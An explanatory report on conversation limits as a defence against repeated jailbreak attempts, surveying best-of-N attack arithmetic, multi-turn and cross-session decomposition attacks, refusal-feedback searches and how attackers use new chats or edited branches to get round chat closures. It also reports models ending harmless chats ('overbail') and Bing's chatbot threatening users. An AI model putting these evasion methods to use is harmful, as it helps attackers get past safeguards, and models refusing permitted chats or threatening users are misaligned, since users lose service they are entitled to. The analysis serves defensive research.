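# Conversation limits as a defence against repeated jailbreak attempts on AI models

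## What counts as a conversation, and why do repeated attempts matter?

A conversation limit is a rule or tool that an AI service uses to end, pause or cap a single chat between a user and a language model, an AI system that answers in text. Services mostly use these limits to curb misuse, but the tool that lets some of Anthropic's Claude models end a chat is also meant to spare the model a possibly distressing exchange. A user seeking forbidden help can often try again after a chat ends. How much the limit hinders that user depends on what technically counts as a conversation and how the chance of success grows over repeated attempts.

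### Jailbreaks, refusals and safety classifiers

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, such as those for help building malicious software or a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets the model to give such help anyway. An attempt is one try at a jailbreak, whether it takes one message or several. Some jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic draws this distinction for one of its most capable models in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and concedes that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

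Developers therefore add safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI models that check requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. One such system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges an answer together with the request that produced it. Human testers found 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt in this system than they did with separate classifiers for requests and answers. Checking every exchange this way takes a lot of compute, so a first classifier that needs less compute screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second one.

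Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. The share of harmless requests that a classifier blocks is its false-positive rate. Anthropic deliberately accepts some false positives by setting its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. This "safety margin" makes it harder for a jailbreak to reach the truly dangerous material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

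Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for software developers, lists three sources of refusals: the model declines in ordinary text; a classifier stops the answer, sometimes halfway through; or an automatic check rejects the input with an error code. An attacker may have to get past both the model and the classifier with the same prompt.

### How a chat works

A conversation, also called a session or chat, is one thread of user messages and a language model's answers. The model keeps nothing between calls, so when a user sends a tenth message, the software around the model sends the nine earlier messages and their answers with it, and the model reads the whole thread again.

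A chat app's provider stores the thread on its own servers, so it can close the thread or take a milder step. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, when a classifier blocks a request in the Claude apps, the app by default usually passes the request to a less capable model and notifies the user. If the user has turned this switching off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message and retry. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and the app's memory, and an old request that stays in the thread may trigger another block later.

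Companies and independent developers usually reach the same models through a programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send requests. That software normally supplies the conversation history. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells customers to send the full conversation with each request, and allows them to write the model's earlier "answers" themselves. The provider can refuse a request, but it may have no ongoing conversation to close, and the next request can arrive with a different history or none at all.

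Anthropic tells developers to respond to a classifier block by removing or rephrasing the message that caused it, or by clearing the history, because continuing the old thread only produces more refusals. Honest customers need to be able to do this when the block is a false positive, but an attacker can do it too.

Some providers offer to store conversations for API customers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, treats each text request as independent, but its Conversations API stores a thread under a lasting identifier, and another option links each request to the stored response before it. OpenAI keeps those responses for 30 days by default. Anthropic is testing "message threads", which expire five minutes after the last request. A provider could close a conversation stored in these ways, but customers choose these features for convenience and can still send the history themselves.

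A provider can also recognise a conversation that it has not stored. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a refused request falls back to another Claude model, Anthropic's service can keep a record of which model took over for about an hour. It stores a hash of the conversation's opening text, which is a short fingerprint computed from the words, but no message content. This spares customers the cost of attempts that the first model would predictably refuse again. It would be a weak way to track an attacker, because changing the opening text changes the hash.

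### The four levels of a limit

A provider can apply a limit to one message, one conversation, one account or the whole service. At each step up, the provider can see more, and a mistake affects more people.

| Level | What the provider can see | What a limit does |
|---|---|---|
| Message | One request and its answer | Blocks the request or sends it to another model |
| Conversation | The whole thread, including earlier refusals and the order of requests | Ends, pauses or caps the thread |
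| Account | All the threads and requests of one user or API customer | Warns, slows, suspends or bans the account |
| Whole service | Traffic from every account | Changes the safeguards for everybody, or withdraws a model |

Some harmful aims become visible only when a monitor looks beyond a single message. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, distinguishes monitors that inspect the current turn, monitors that read a session's full history, and monitors that can link several sessions. An attacker who builds up to a request gradually may never write a message that looks alarming on its own, even though the whole conversation does. If the attacker splits the task between sessions and combines the answers elsewhere, a monitor that reads each session in full can still miss the aim.

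Computer scientists describe the same difference in terms of memory. In the notation of *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026), a stateless classifier decides on a query x_t from that query alone, C(x_t), where 1 means reject and 0 means allow. A stateful classifier also uses a stored record of what came before, C(x_t, S_{t−1}), and then updates the record. A classifier that reads all fifty messages in a conversation but retains nothing after it ends is therefore stateless from one conversation to the next.

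Limits on the whole service are rare and indiscriminate. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users on June 12. Fable 5 did not return to general use until July 1. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging work more often than before.

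### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100, and 99% after 500. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. If a safeguard is ten times as good, with p = 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success.

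The formula uses the total number of attempts, regardless of how they are divided among chats. A hundred attempts in one chat and ten attempts in each of ten chats both give a 63% chance of at least one success. A cap of ten attempts per chat limits that chance to 10% only if the attacker doesn't start another chat.

Defenders have not yet reduced p to zero. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that every leading system tested by the UK AI Security Institute gave way, but that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Making jailbreaks take more time and effort is therefore a realistic aim even where complete prevention is not. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity takes this effort into account by scoring a technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries lower on "ease of weaponization" than one that works on the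 first or second try.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model that anyone can download, without using any jailbreak technique. When they asked for one answer to each request, none passed an automated evaluator, a second model that checked whether an answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was. Models choose their words partly at random, however, so the same request can produce different answers. When the researchers asked for 100 answers to each request, at least one answer passed the evaluator for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the share at 42%. These percentages do not carry over to current services, because the model is old and small and ran without a separate classifier. The experiment does show that a model that refuses a request once may still answer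 it when the request is repeated many times.

### Why real attempts depart from the formula

Requests differ in difficulty, and when one attempt at a hard request fails, the others tend to fail too. An average success rate doesn't show this. Imagine 100 harmful requests, of which one always succeeds and 99 never do. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after 500 attempts at each request, the attacker has still succeeded on only one of them.

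Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this into the mathematics. They give each request its own probability of success and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape two numbers, α and β, determine. For large N the attack success rate, meaning the share of requests that yield at least one success, is then approximately

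1 − c · N^(−α), where c = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that hold out shrinks as a power of N, far more slowly than (1 − p)^N. The last column of the table works this model through for α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, values invented for illustration, which also give an average of 1% per attempt.

| Attempts per request | All requests at 1% | All requests at 0.1% | Unequal requests, average 1% |
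|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 22% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 33% |

Feng and colleagues used 100 trial attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a naive estimate. They also found that a low success rate on the first attempt can be a poor guide to the success rate after repeated attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made simple random changes to the text had a lower success rate than a more sophisticated attack at first, but a higher one by the 15th attempt.

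The simple formula can still hold for an attacker who wants one particular answer, but p must be the value for that request, which nobody knows beforehand. The attempts must also really differ. A classifier that catches a prompt because of its subject will probably catch the same prompt with two words changed, and Anthropic warns developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. A hundred near-copies may therefore give the attacker no better chance than a handful of independent attempts.

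Learning has the opposite effect: in an iterative attack, the attacker revises the prompt after each attempt based on the last result, so p can rise over time. There is surprisingly little evidence of this over short runs. The Google study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gave an attacking model ten turns and told it after each whether it had got past the monitor and whether it had jailbroken the target. According to the formula above, ten independent repeats of the first turn would have done better. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the first step of one automated iterative attack accounted for 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5, and later steps added fewer and fewer. That pattern is weaker evidence against learning than it looks, because the easy requests drop out first whether or not the attacker learns.

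### What a refusal gives away

Long automated searches, by contrast, make small changes to a prompt, keep those that help and discard the rest. A bare "blocked" or "allowed" is enough feedback to guide them. Each response gives only one bit of information, but over many queries the bits show which kinds of change bring a prompt closer to passing. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues got past the strongest safeguards in industrial use with only this one bit per query.

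The signal is useful to the attacker only while the answers vary. Sabolić and colleagues point out that once a defence blocks everything the attacker sends, the answers can no longer guide the search. Ending a chat does not have that effect if the attacker can open another one and see "allowed" again. The closure even confirms that the service detected something.

Many services tell users more than whether a request was refused, for good reasons. When a classifier causes a refusal, Anthropic's API names the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology, and gives a short explanation. Developers whose harmless requests fail need this information to know what to change. Anthropic partly offsets the help this gives attackers by billing for some refused requests, even when the model has produced no output. It does so in three categories where it measures few false positives, including biology,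 and says the purpose is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Refusals in every category also count against the customer's rate limits, which cap how much an API customer can send in a given time.

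## Which AI services end or restrict conversations, how, and why?

AI services close, pause or shorten chats for different reasons. Anthropic lets Claude end a chat mainly as a precaution, in case abuse can harm the model. Anthropic's safety classifiers also interrupt chats to block dangerous material. Microsoft capped the length of Bing chats in 2023 because its chatbot behaved oddly in long ones. A limit's purpose affects what triggers it and what the user can still do afterwards, and therefore how much it hinders repeated jailbreak attempts.

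### Claude's conversation-ending tool

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, could end conversations in its consumer chat apps. The model does this by calling a tool, a command that the software around the model carries out. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) cites a description of the tool that a user had posted in July, according to which the tool closes the conversation and blocks further messages.

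Anthropic developed the tool primarily as part of its work on AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests and what people would owe them if they did. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and it treats the tool as a precaution with little downside in case Claude does.

The evidence came from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4's stated preferences and behaviour before its release. The model strongly preferred not to take part in harmful tasks. It also showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content, such as sexual material involving minors or information that would enable large-scale violence. When it was able to end simulated conversations, it tended to end the harmful ones. This behaviour appeared mainly when users persisted after the model had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect the conversation.

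All of this evidence concerns the model's outputs. A model that had merely learned to write as though harmful requests upset it would produce the same results, and Anthropic's use of the word "apparent" allows for that possibility. A model that reliably leaves harmful conversations would help prevent misuse whatever the cause.

Claude may end a chat if the user explicitly asks it to, or if several attempts at redirection have failed and Claude sees no remaining hope of a productive exchange. Ensign and colleagues report that Anthropic also instructs Claude to warn the user before ending the chat and, if the user asked for the ending, to check first that they understand it is permanent. A warning is fair to an honest user who has lost their temper, but it also lets an attacker change course or move to a new chat before Claude ends the current one.

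Anthropic directs Claude not to use the tool when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The instructions that Ensign and colleagues list are broader, covering potential self-harm, mental health crises and violent harm. Anthropic presents this exception as a matter of user wellbeing, and it does prevent Claude from ending a conversation that might help a person in crisis. Read literally, though, the exception also means Claude should keep talking to a user who announces a plan to hurt people, although it can still refuse that user's requests.

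When Claude does end a chat, the user can send no new messages in that conversation. Almost everything else stays open:

- The user can start a new chat immediately.
- The user's other conversations continue as before.
- The user can edit and retry earlier messages in the ended conversation. This creates a branch, a version of the thread that keeps everything before the edited message and continues from there with different wording.

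Anthropic lets users branch from an ended conversation so that they don't lose important long-running conversations. An attacker can also use a branch to keep the part of the conversation that was going well and drop the part that led to it being ended.

Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice Claude's tool for ending conversations, even when they discuss highly controversial subjects. Outsiders cannot check this. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, points out that Anthropic published no figures on how often Claude uses the tool, either in 2025 or with its new policy in 2026. The available evidence is anecdotal. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter describes trying to provoke Claude into ending a conversation when the tool was new, but Claude kept chatting. One informal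 trial proves little, though the result is consistent with a very high threshold for using the tool.

### The 2026 rule against cruelty

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its Usage Policy, the rules for everyone who uses its products. The new version took effect on November 12. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists abusive behaviour toward the company's models among the subjects of the revision, along with influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. The *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models".

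CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes Anthropic as saying the rule covers only "extreme cases" of repeated cruelty without a discernible purpose. It does not cover ordinary frustration and pushback, or dark themes in fiction.

According to the policy announcement, Claude's ability to end conversations is the "primary enforcement mechanism" for Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports the same from an Anthropic-linked reply on the social network X. Some headlines suggested that users could now lose their accounts for being mean to Claude. Wojcik (2026), in *Calling Claude a clanker probably won't cost you your account*, traces this to a general sentence near the top of the policy, where Anthropic reserves the right to warn, throttle, suspend or cut off anyone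 it suspects of breaking any of the rules.

Sood adds that the wording does not explicitly mention bans. That is true of the clause on cruelty, but the general sentence applies to every clause, so Anthropic could suspend somebody for cruelty. Wojcik searched on November 28, about two weeks after the rule took effect, and found no published report that it had. For now, the usual penalty appears to be a closed chat with a button for starting another.

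The announcement also shows that the tool has spread to more than one product. According to Wojcik, it says that Claude models can end abusive conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service, and in Claude Code, where Claude works on software projects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* names the same two products. The policy also applies to API customers, but Wojcik found no mention in the announcement of a way for Claude to end conversations there. The tool therefore seems to be missing from the API, which is the best route for an attacker who wants software to send thousands of prompts.

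Anthropic exempts model testing and research from the cruelty rule. Safety researchers need this exemption because they often pressure or insult models on purpose to see how they react. It does not cover jailbreaking, which Anthropic forbids elsewhere in the policy unless the person has its prior authorisation.

Anthropic treats cruelty and jailbreaking as separate offences. It says that ending the chat is its main response to cruelty, but doesn't say this about jailbreaking. Jailbreaking falls under its general list of warnings, throttles, suspensions and terminations, which affect a person's access as a whole.

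### The dispute over the welfare rationale

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, rejects the idea that a model has any welfare to protect. In an essay of September 2026, which Goa summarises, he wrote that AI systems do not feel or suffer, and that consciousness is very probably a biological property that software cannot reproduce. He also called Anthropic's approach circular, because the company trains Claude on a constitution that describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain, and Claude then behaves as though the uncertainty were real.

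This objection is strong against models' own estimates of whether they are conscious. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked, consistently gave itself a 15 to 20% probability of being conscious. A model trained on text that describes the question as open might well give that answer whether or not it had any experiences. Human estimates are not much firmer. Goa reports that Kyle Fish, Anthropic's first dedicated AI welfare researcher and a co-author of *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, put the chance that some current model was conscious at about 15% in April 2025. Goa also reports that earlier internal estimates for one Claude model had ranged from 0.15% to 15%.

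The case for the tool requires only a non-negligible chance of suffering and a precaution that has little downside, so none of these numbers has to be right. Others defend the rule without appealing to consciousness. Goa quotes Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services firm, who argues that AI systems reflect what people put into them and that this is reason enough to discourage cruelty.

Suleyman also worries that people may find it impossible to control an AI that believes it has rights. But a tool that closes a single chat gives a model very little power, particularly as the user can raise the subject again a moment later. The reason for having the tool also makes it a weak barrier. Its benefit to Claude is so uncertain that Anthropic can justify it only by keeping the burden on users small, which it does by letting them start new chats without restriction and edit earlier messages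 to create new branches. A company that wanted to stop determined attackers would have little reason to allow both.

### When do models choose to leave?

Ensign and colleagues studied what models do when they can leave a conversation, which the researchers call "bailing". They compared three ways of offering the choice. A model could call a tool, write a particular word, or answer a question that the researchers inserted after its reply and later removed. The researchers told the models that the choice would not affect the conversation.

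Researchers first replayed real conversations from two public collections. WildChat contains a million chats that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models, and ShareGPT contains 95,000 chats that ChatGPT users had published. Three openly available models read these conversations, including the original model's answers, and wrote a new response to each user message. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

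Two problems inflate these rates. Models left more often, in some cases about four times as often, when the earlier answers in the thread came from another model. The researchers could not fully explain why. The inserted question also confused some models. If a user had been asking for translations, for example, the model might treat the question as the next text to translate. Such mistakes accounted for 22% of one model's exits (1,852 of 8,319). After allowing for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations.

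These rates range from 600 to 70,000 per million conversations, depending heavily on the model and method. They can't be used to predict how often Claude ends conversations in practice, because models in the experiment were invited to leave whenever they would prefer another conversation, whereas Anthropic tells Claude to leave only as a last resort.

To compare more models, the researchers wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages in 163 categories. Of these messages, 1,460 were requests related to harm. They collected ten responses to each message for each method. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% among OpenAI's models, 2.2% among Anthropic's and 3.9% among openly available ones. Most models stayed in the conversation after most openly harmful requests, even when offered a way to leave.

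Some models also ended conversations that involved no harm or abuse, such as when a user correctly pointed out a mistake or discussed an unpleasant bodily function. Emotional language could also prompt an exit, even in a discussion of writer's block. Ensign and colleagues call such cases "overbail" and warn that they could make people feel ashamed of normal subjects. A service that lowered its tool's threshold to catch more attackers would risk cutting off more of these users.

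#### Jailbroken models

The most interesting result for misuse is that a jailbreak can make a model more likely to leave a conversation without refusing. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They took jailbreak prompts from public collections, recorded a response in which the model went along with each one, and placed this exchange before every BailBench message. The models left without refusing in 0 to 2% of cases without a jailbreak, and in up to 34% with one.

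The researchers had to estimate this figure indirectly, because a model that calls the exit tool often writes nothing else, so there is no answer to classify as a refusal or as help. For each message they measured how often the model complied when it had no way out, and how often it left when it had one. They then multiplied the two rates:

P(leaves without refusing) ≈ P(does not refuse) × P(leaves).

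The product is exact only if refusing and leaving are independent. Suppose a model refuses a message 20% of the time and leaves 30% of the time. The formula gives 80% × 30% = 24%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 10%, if the model leaves every time it would otherwise have refused, to 30%, if it never does.

A second experiment tested abliteration, a technique some hobbyists use to suppress refusals by editing a model's internal workings. In edited versions of Qwen3-8B, the rate of leaving without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31%, but only with some methods. With the inserted question, two of the three edited models left less often than before. These results also suggest that refusing and leaving are partly separate behaviours, at least in these models. If the same holds for larger models, an exit tool could catch some attacks that have already overcome the model's refusals.

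There are good reasons not to count on this for current services. The prompts were well-known jailbreaks, which a model may recognise. Ensign and colleagues suspect that models sometimes leave role-play because it so often accompanies jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-7B also rarely used the tool or the exit word, except under one of the jailbreaks. It chose to leave much more often when the researchers asked it directly, but they asked after it had replied, which is too late to withhold the answer from the user.

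BailBench also omits the users who matter most here, those who persist after a refusal or whose abuse builds up over time, because each test is a single message. The real conversations did include people who kept insisting, and some models left those conversations, but the researchers did not measure how many attempts a determined attacker could make before a model left. They do warn that users may learn to avoid triggering an exit option while continuing the same behaviour.

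### Limits adopted for safety

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023. Within days, users were publishing long conversations in which it argued with them, threatened them or declared its love. On February 17 Microsoft limited each chat to five turns (a turn is one question and its reply) and each user to 50 turns a day, saying that very long chats could confuse the model. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the old one so that the model would no longer read it.

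Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per chat and 60 a day within the same week, then in steps to 30 and 300 by June 2023. Honest users had complained about the tight cap, though Microsoft's figures suggested that it severely affected few conversations, since only about 1% ran to 50 messages or more.

A turn cap also restricts harmless users, but an attacker cannot avoid it by seeming harmless, because it depends only on the number of turns. If every message is an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts gives an attacker about a 5% chance of succeeding within Microsoft's limit of five turns per chat, and about a 39% chance within its limit of 50 turns per day. Under the June 2023 limits, the chances are 26% and 95%. Only the daily cap limits the attacker's total chance of success, and it applies per account.

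Bing could also end a chat early, in two ways according to Ensign and colleagues. An automated classifier could stop the conversation, and the model itself was supposed to stop responding if the exchange became confrontational or tense, according to instructions that users claimed to have extracted from the system. This second mechanism resembles Claude's tool but had a far lower threshold. Users complained that it ended chats too often, probably, Ensign and colleagues think, because Microsoft used it mainly to avoid controversial answers.

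Anthropic's classifiers trigger milder measures, such as the model switching and pauses described earlier. Anthropic states in its policy that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule. It deliberately sets some classifiers to stop requests that are probably benign, so it could hardly treat every block as an offence. It also offers programmes through which professionals in some fields, including cybersecurity and the life sciences, can apply for adjusted safeguards.

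OpenAI introduced a comparable form of switching in ChatGPT in September 2025, but its aim is to respond well to people in distress. ChatGPT began passing sensitive or emotional messages, one at a time, to a model that OpenAI considered better suited to them, while keeping the conversation open.

Auren is at the other extreme. It is a paid app for personal growth that runs on Claude and has a companion persona, Seren. Its developers gave the model a tool that blocks the user from all chats for a period the model chooses. Ensign and colleagues report that the block can become permanent, usually only after abuse or serious violations of the terms of service. They suggest such graduated timeouts to make leaving less of an all-or-nothing decision. A timeout for the whole account also stops the user from immediately starting a new chat, which Claude's tool allows, but a mistaken timeout harms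 an honest user more.

| Limit | Who decides | Trigger | What is locked | What stays open | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's conversation-ending tool | The model | Harmful requests or abuse continue after several redirections, or the user asks | That conversation | New chats, other chats and edited branches | Model welfare |
| Model switching in the Claude apps | A classifier | A request or answer that looks dangerous | The stronger model's answer | The same chat, with a less capable model | Preventing misuse |
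| Pause in the Claude apps | A classifier, if the user has turned switching off | A request or answer that looks dangerous | The conversation, until the user edits the message | Editing and retrying; other chats | Preventing misuse |
| Bing's turn caps, February 2023 | A fixed count | Five turns in a chat or 50 in a day | The chat, or all chat for the day | A new chat, until the daily cap | Keeping the model from becoming confused |
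| Bing's early endings | A classifier or the model | Controversial content or confrontation | That conversation | A new chat | Avoiding controversial answers, in the view of Ensign and colleagues |
| ChatGPT's message switching, from September 2025 | Automatic routing | A sensitive or emotional message | Nothing | The same chat, with another model | Helping people in distress |
| Auren's timeouts | The model | Mostly abuse or serious violations, for permanent blocks | All chats, for a time or permanently | Nothing in the app until the block ends | Apparently to deter abuse |

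### Why the purpose matters to an attacker

A classifier that guards against biological weapons screens for dangerous biology, regardless of how the user behaves. Claude's tool for ending conversations depends on how the model judges the whole exchange. If someone disguises a harmful aim as routine technical work, the conversation contains no abuse and perhaps nothing Claude would refuse, so Claude may never use the tool, even if its answers are dangerous.

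A jailbreak works by getting the model to treat a harmful request as one it should answer. Because the same model decides whether to end the chat, a more effective jailbreak probably also makes Claude less likely to leave. The best evidence against this argument comes from experiments in which small jailbroken models complied but still showed a preference for leaving. Nobody has published a similar test of Claude's tool under Anthropic's much stricter instructions, which make Claude less likely to leave in such a case. A separate classifier avoids part of the problem because an attacker who has persuaded the main model must still get past the classifier.

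The tool's timing also makes it less useful against jailbreaks. Leaving an abusive conversation late still serves the tool's welfare purpose because it prevents further insults, but it may be too late for safety, since one answer may contain everything the attacker wanted. Anthropic requires several failed redirections before Claude can leave, so a persistent user gets several attempts in every chat. An attacker who makes only one or two attempts before moving on may never meet this condition.

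The tool can also end chats that pose no danger. For example, the 2026 rule covers a user who insults Claude for an hour without asking for anything harmful. Ending that chat may benefit Claude, but it doesn't keep anyone from getting dangerous information.

Ending a chat should most inconvenience a crude attacker who repeats the same openly harmful demand in one thread, because that person eventually has to open a new chat or edit an old message. It could in principle also alert the provider to an account worth reviewing. Anthropic says the feature has "broader relevance to model alignment and safeguards", but in its announcement it doesn't describe using the feature to flag accounts, and it says an ended chat doesn't affect the account's other conversations.

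Anthropic described Claude's ability to end conversations as an experiment in model welfare, for use in rare and extreme cases, but parts of the press expected much more. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* suggested that the feature might be "the beginning of the end for the AI jailbreaking community". Jackson (2025), in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*, called it "one of the strongest safety interventions in the chatbot industry".

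Engadget reports, in the same article as its prediction, that users can start again at once and revise their earlier messages. The prediction would have been reasonable if attackers needed one long, uninterrupted conversation and could not resume after losing it. Jailbreaking has continued since the announcement, and the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards ten months later. They may never have triggered the tool, so their success is weak evidence about how well it works.

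## How much does an attacker gain by staying in one conversation?

A conversation limit can remove only the advantage an attacker gets from a long conversation. That advantage may come from accumulated context, where earlier messages make the model more willing to answer a later one. A long conversation may also just contain more tries. Ending the chat destroys the accumulated context, so the attacker has to rebuild it. It does much less to stop someone who was only trying repeatedly, because the next try can work just as well in another chat.

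### One dialogue, several branches or separate sessions

Li and colleagues, whose survey covers 45 methods for jailbreaking a model over several messages, distinguish three session types:

- In a single-session attack, everything happens in one continuous dialogue.
- In a shared-state attack, the attacker explores several versions of a dialogue with the same aim and uses what one branch reveals to steer the others.
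- In an isolated cross-session attack, the attacker gives each of several sessions a harmless-looking part of the task and combines the answers elsewhere. This is a decomposition attack spread over sessions.

Closing a chat interrupts a single-session attack. In a shared-state attack, it removes one branch, but the attacker keeps whatever they learned from it. It may not affect an isolated cross-session attack at all, since each session can be short and look innocent. Li and colleagues tested only single-session attacks because they found no public code suitable for controlled tests of the other two types. Their measurements therefore cover only the type of attack that a conversation limit hinders most.

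### Automated attackers with ten turns

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested how well four reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden notes before they answer, could persuade other models to ignore their safeguards. For each of 70 harmful requests, each attacker received the request and general instructions, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models without further human help. Three models judged every answer on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker.

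At least one answer got the top score for 68 of the 70 requests (97.14%). This figure pools all 36 pairings of attacker and target, and each conversation had ten turns, so a request had up to 360 chances to produce a top-scoring answer. The share of individual answers with the top score ranged from about 2% for requests about drugs to 8% for cybercrime, but many of the answers counted came from early turns, before the attacker had asked for anything harmful.

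The results also varied greatly with the attacking model and the target. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top-scoring answer from at least one target for 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%.

As a control, the researchers put each request directly to the targets. Even the weakest target, DeepSeek-V3, gave top-scoring answers to only 4% of the requests. Conversation worked better than asking outright, but each target in the main experiment also faced four attackers with ten turns each, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from persuasion rather than the extra chances.

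All the attackers except Grok 3 Mini reached their maximum harm score before the tenth turn, which suggests that a ten-turn cap would have done little to hinder most of them. But the scores peaked early partly because DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop prompting for more once they had an answer, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to engage with the harmful material. Grok 3 Mini kept prompting for more detail, and its scores stayed high or rose. Hagendorff and colleagues expect that conversations of more than ten turns might succeed more often, so the early peaks don't prove that later turns are useless.

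### How much of the advantage is just more tries?

Many comparisons between long and short attacks give the long ones more chances. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time with a single turn, and attributes the difference partly to an erosion of the target's defences. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once with probability

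1 − (1 − 0.35)^5 ≈ 88%.

Extra tries alone could therefore explain the whole gain, though they probably explain slightly less than all of it. Some requests are harder than others, so five real tries would succeed less than 88% of the time. We can't tell from the two published percentages how much of the gain comes from context.

*MultiBreak* (2026) compares one conversation with one prompt for similar harmful aims and finds that the conversations exposed more weaknesses. But the single prompts came from a different tool, so some of the difference may come from writing quality.

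A better test keeps the attacks the same and changes how much searching they can do. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five published multi-turn attacks against four models, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests. In one setting, each attack ran as designed, with up to 50 exchanges per request. In the other, each attack had at most ten exchanges per request, with up to three retries per turn, and could not restart after failing.

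Under the tighter budget, the success rates of three of the attacks fell by between 12 and 36 percentage points. Against GPT-5, for example, Chain of Attack fell from 81% to 46%. All three normally abandon a failing path and try another, so much of their success came from being able to try several paths. The other two attacks, Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door, build up one conversation gradually. Their success rates changed little, ranging from a drop of eight points to a gain of five.

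A provider could not reproduce the experiment's tighter budget just by capping the length of each chat, because the experiment also prohibited restarts. Under such a cap, the attacks that the tighter budget weakened most could recover by opening new chats.

An attacker can also make several attempts within one conversation. SEMA, an attack that sends seven messages written in advance, succeeded on an average of 67% of HarmBench requests across five target models when only the last answer counted, and 84% when an answer at any turn counted (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *SEMA-Auto*). In some conversations, then, the target gave a harmful answer at an earlier turn but not at the last. An attacker who reads every answer gets another chance at each turn, and gains nothing by continuing after a success.

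Feng and colleagues built a successor to SEMA that reads the target's replies and can end the conversation at any point, up to a limit of ten turns. They trained versions of it specifically against several recent models. With one conversation per request, these versions succeeded on 54% of HarmBench requests against GPT-5.4, 66% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 38% against GPT-6 Astra. None of the eight existing attacks they tried, which had no such training, exceeded 7% against GPT-6 Astra.

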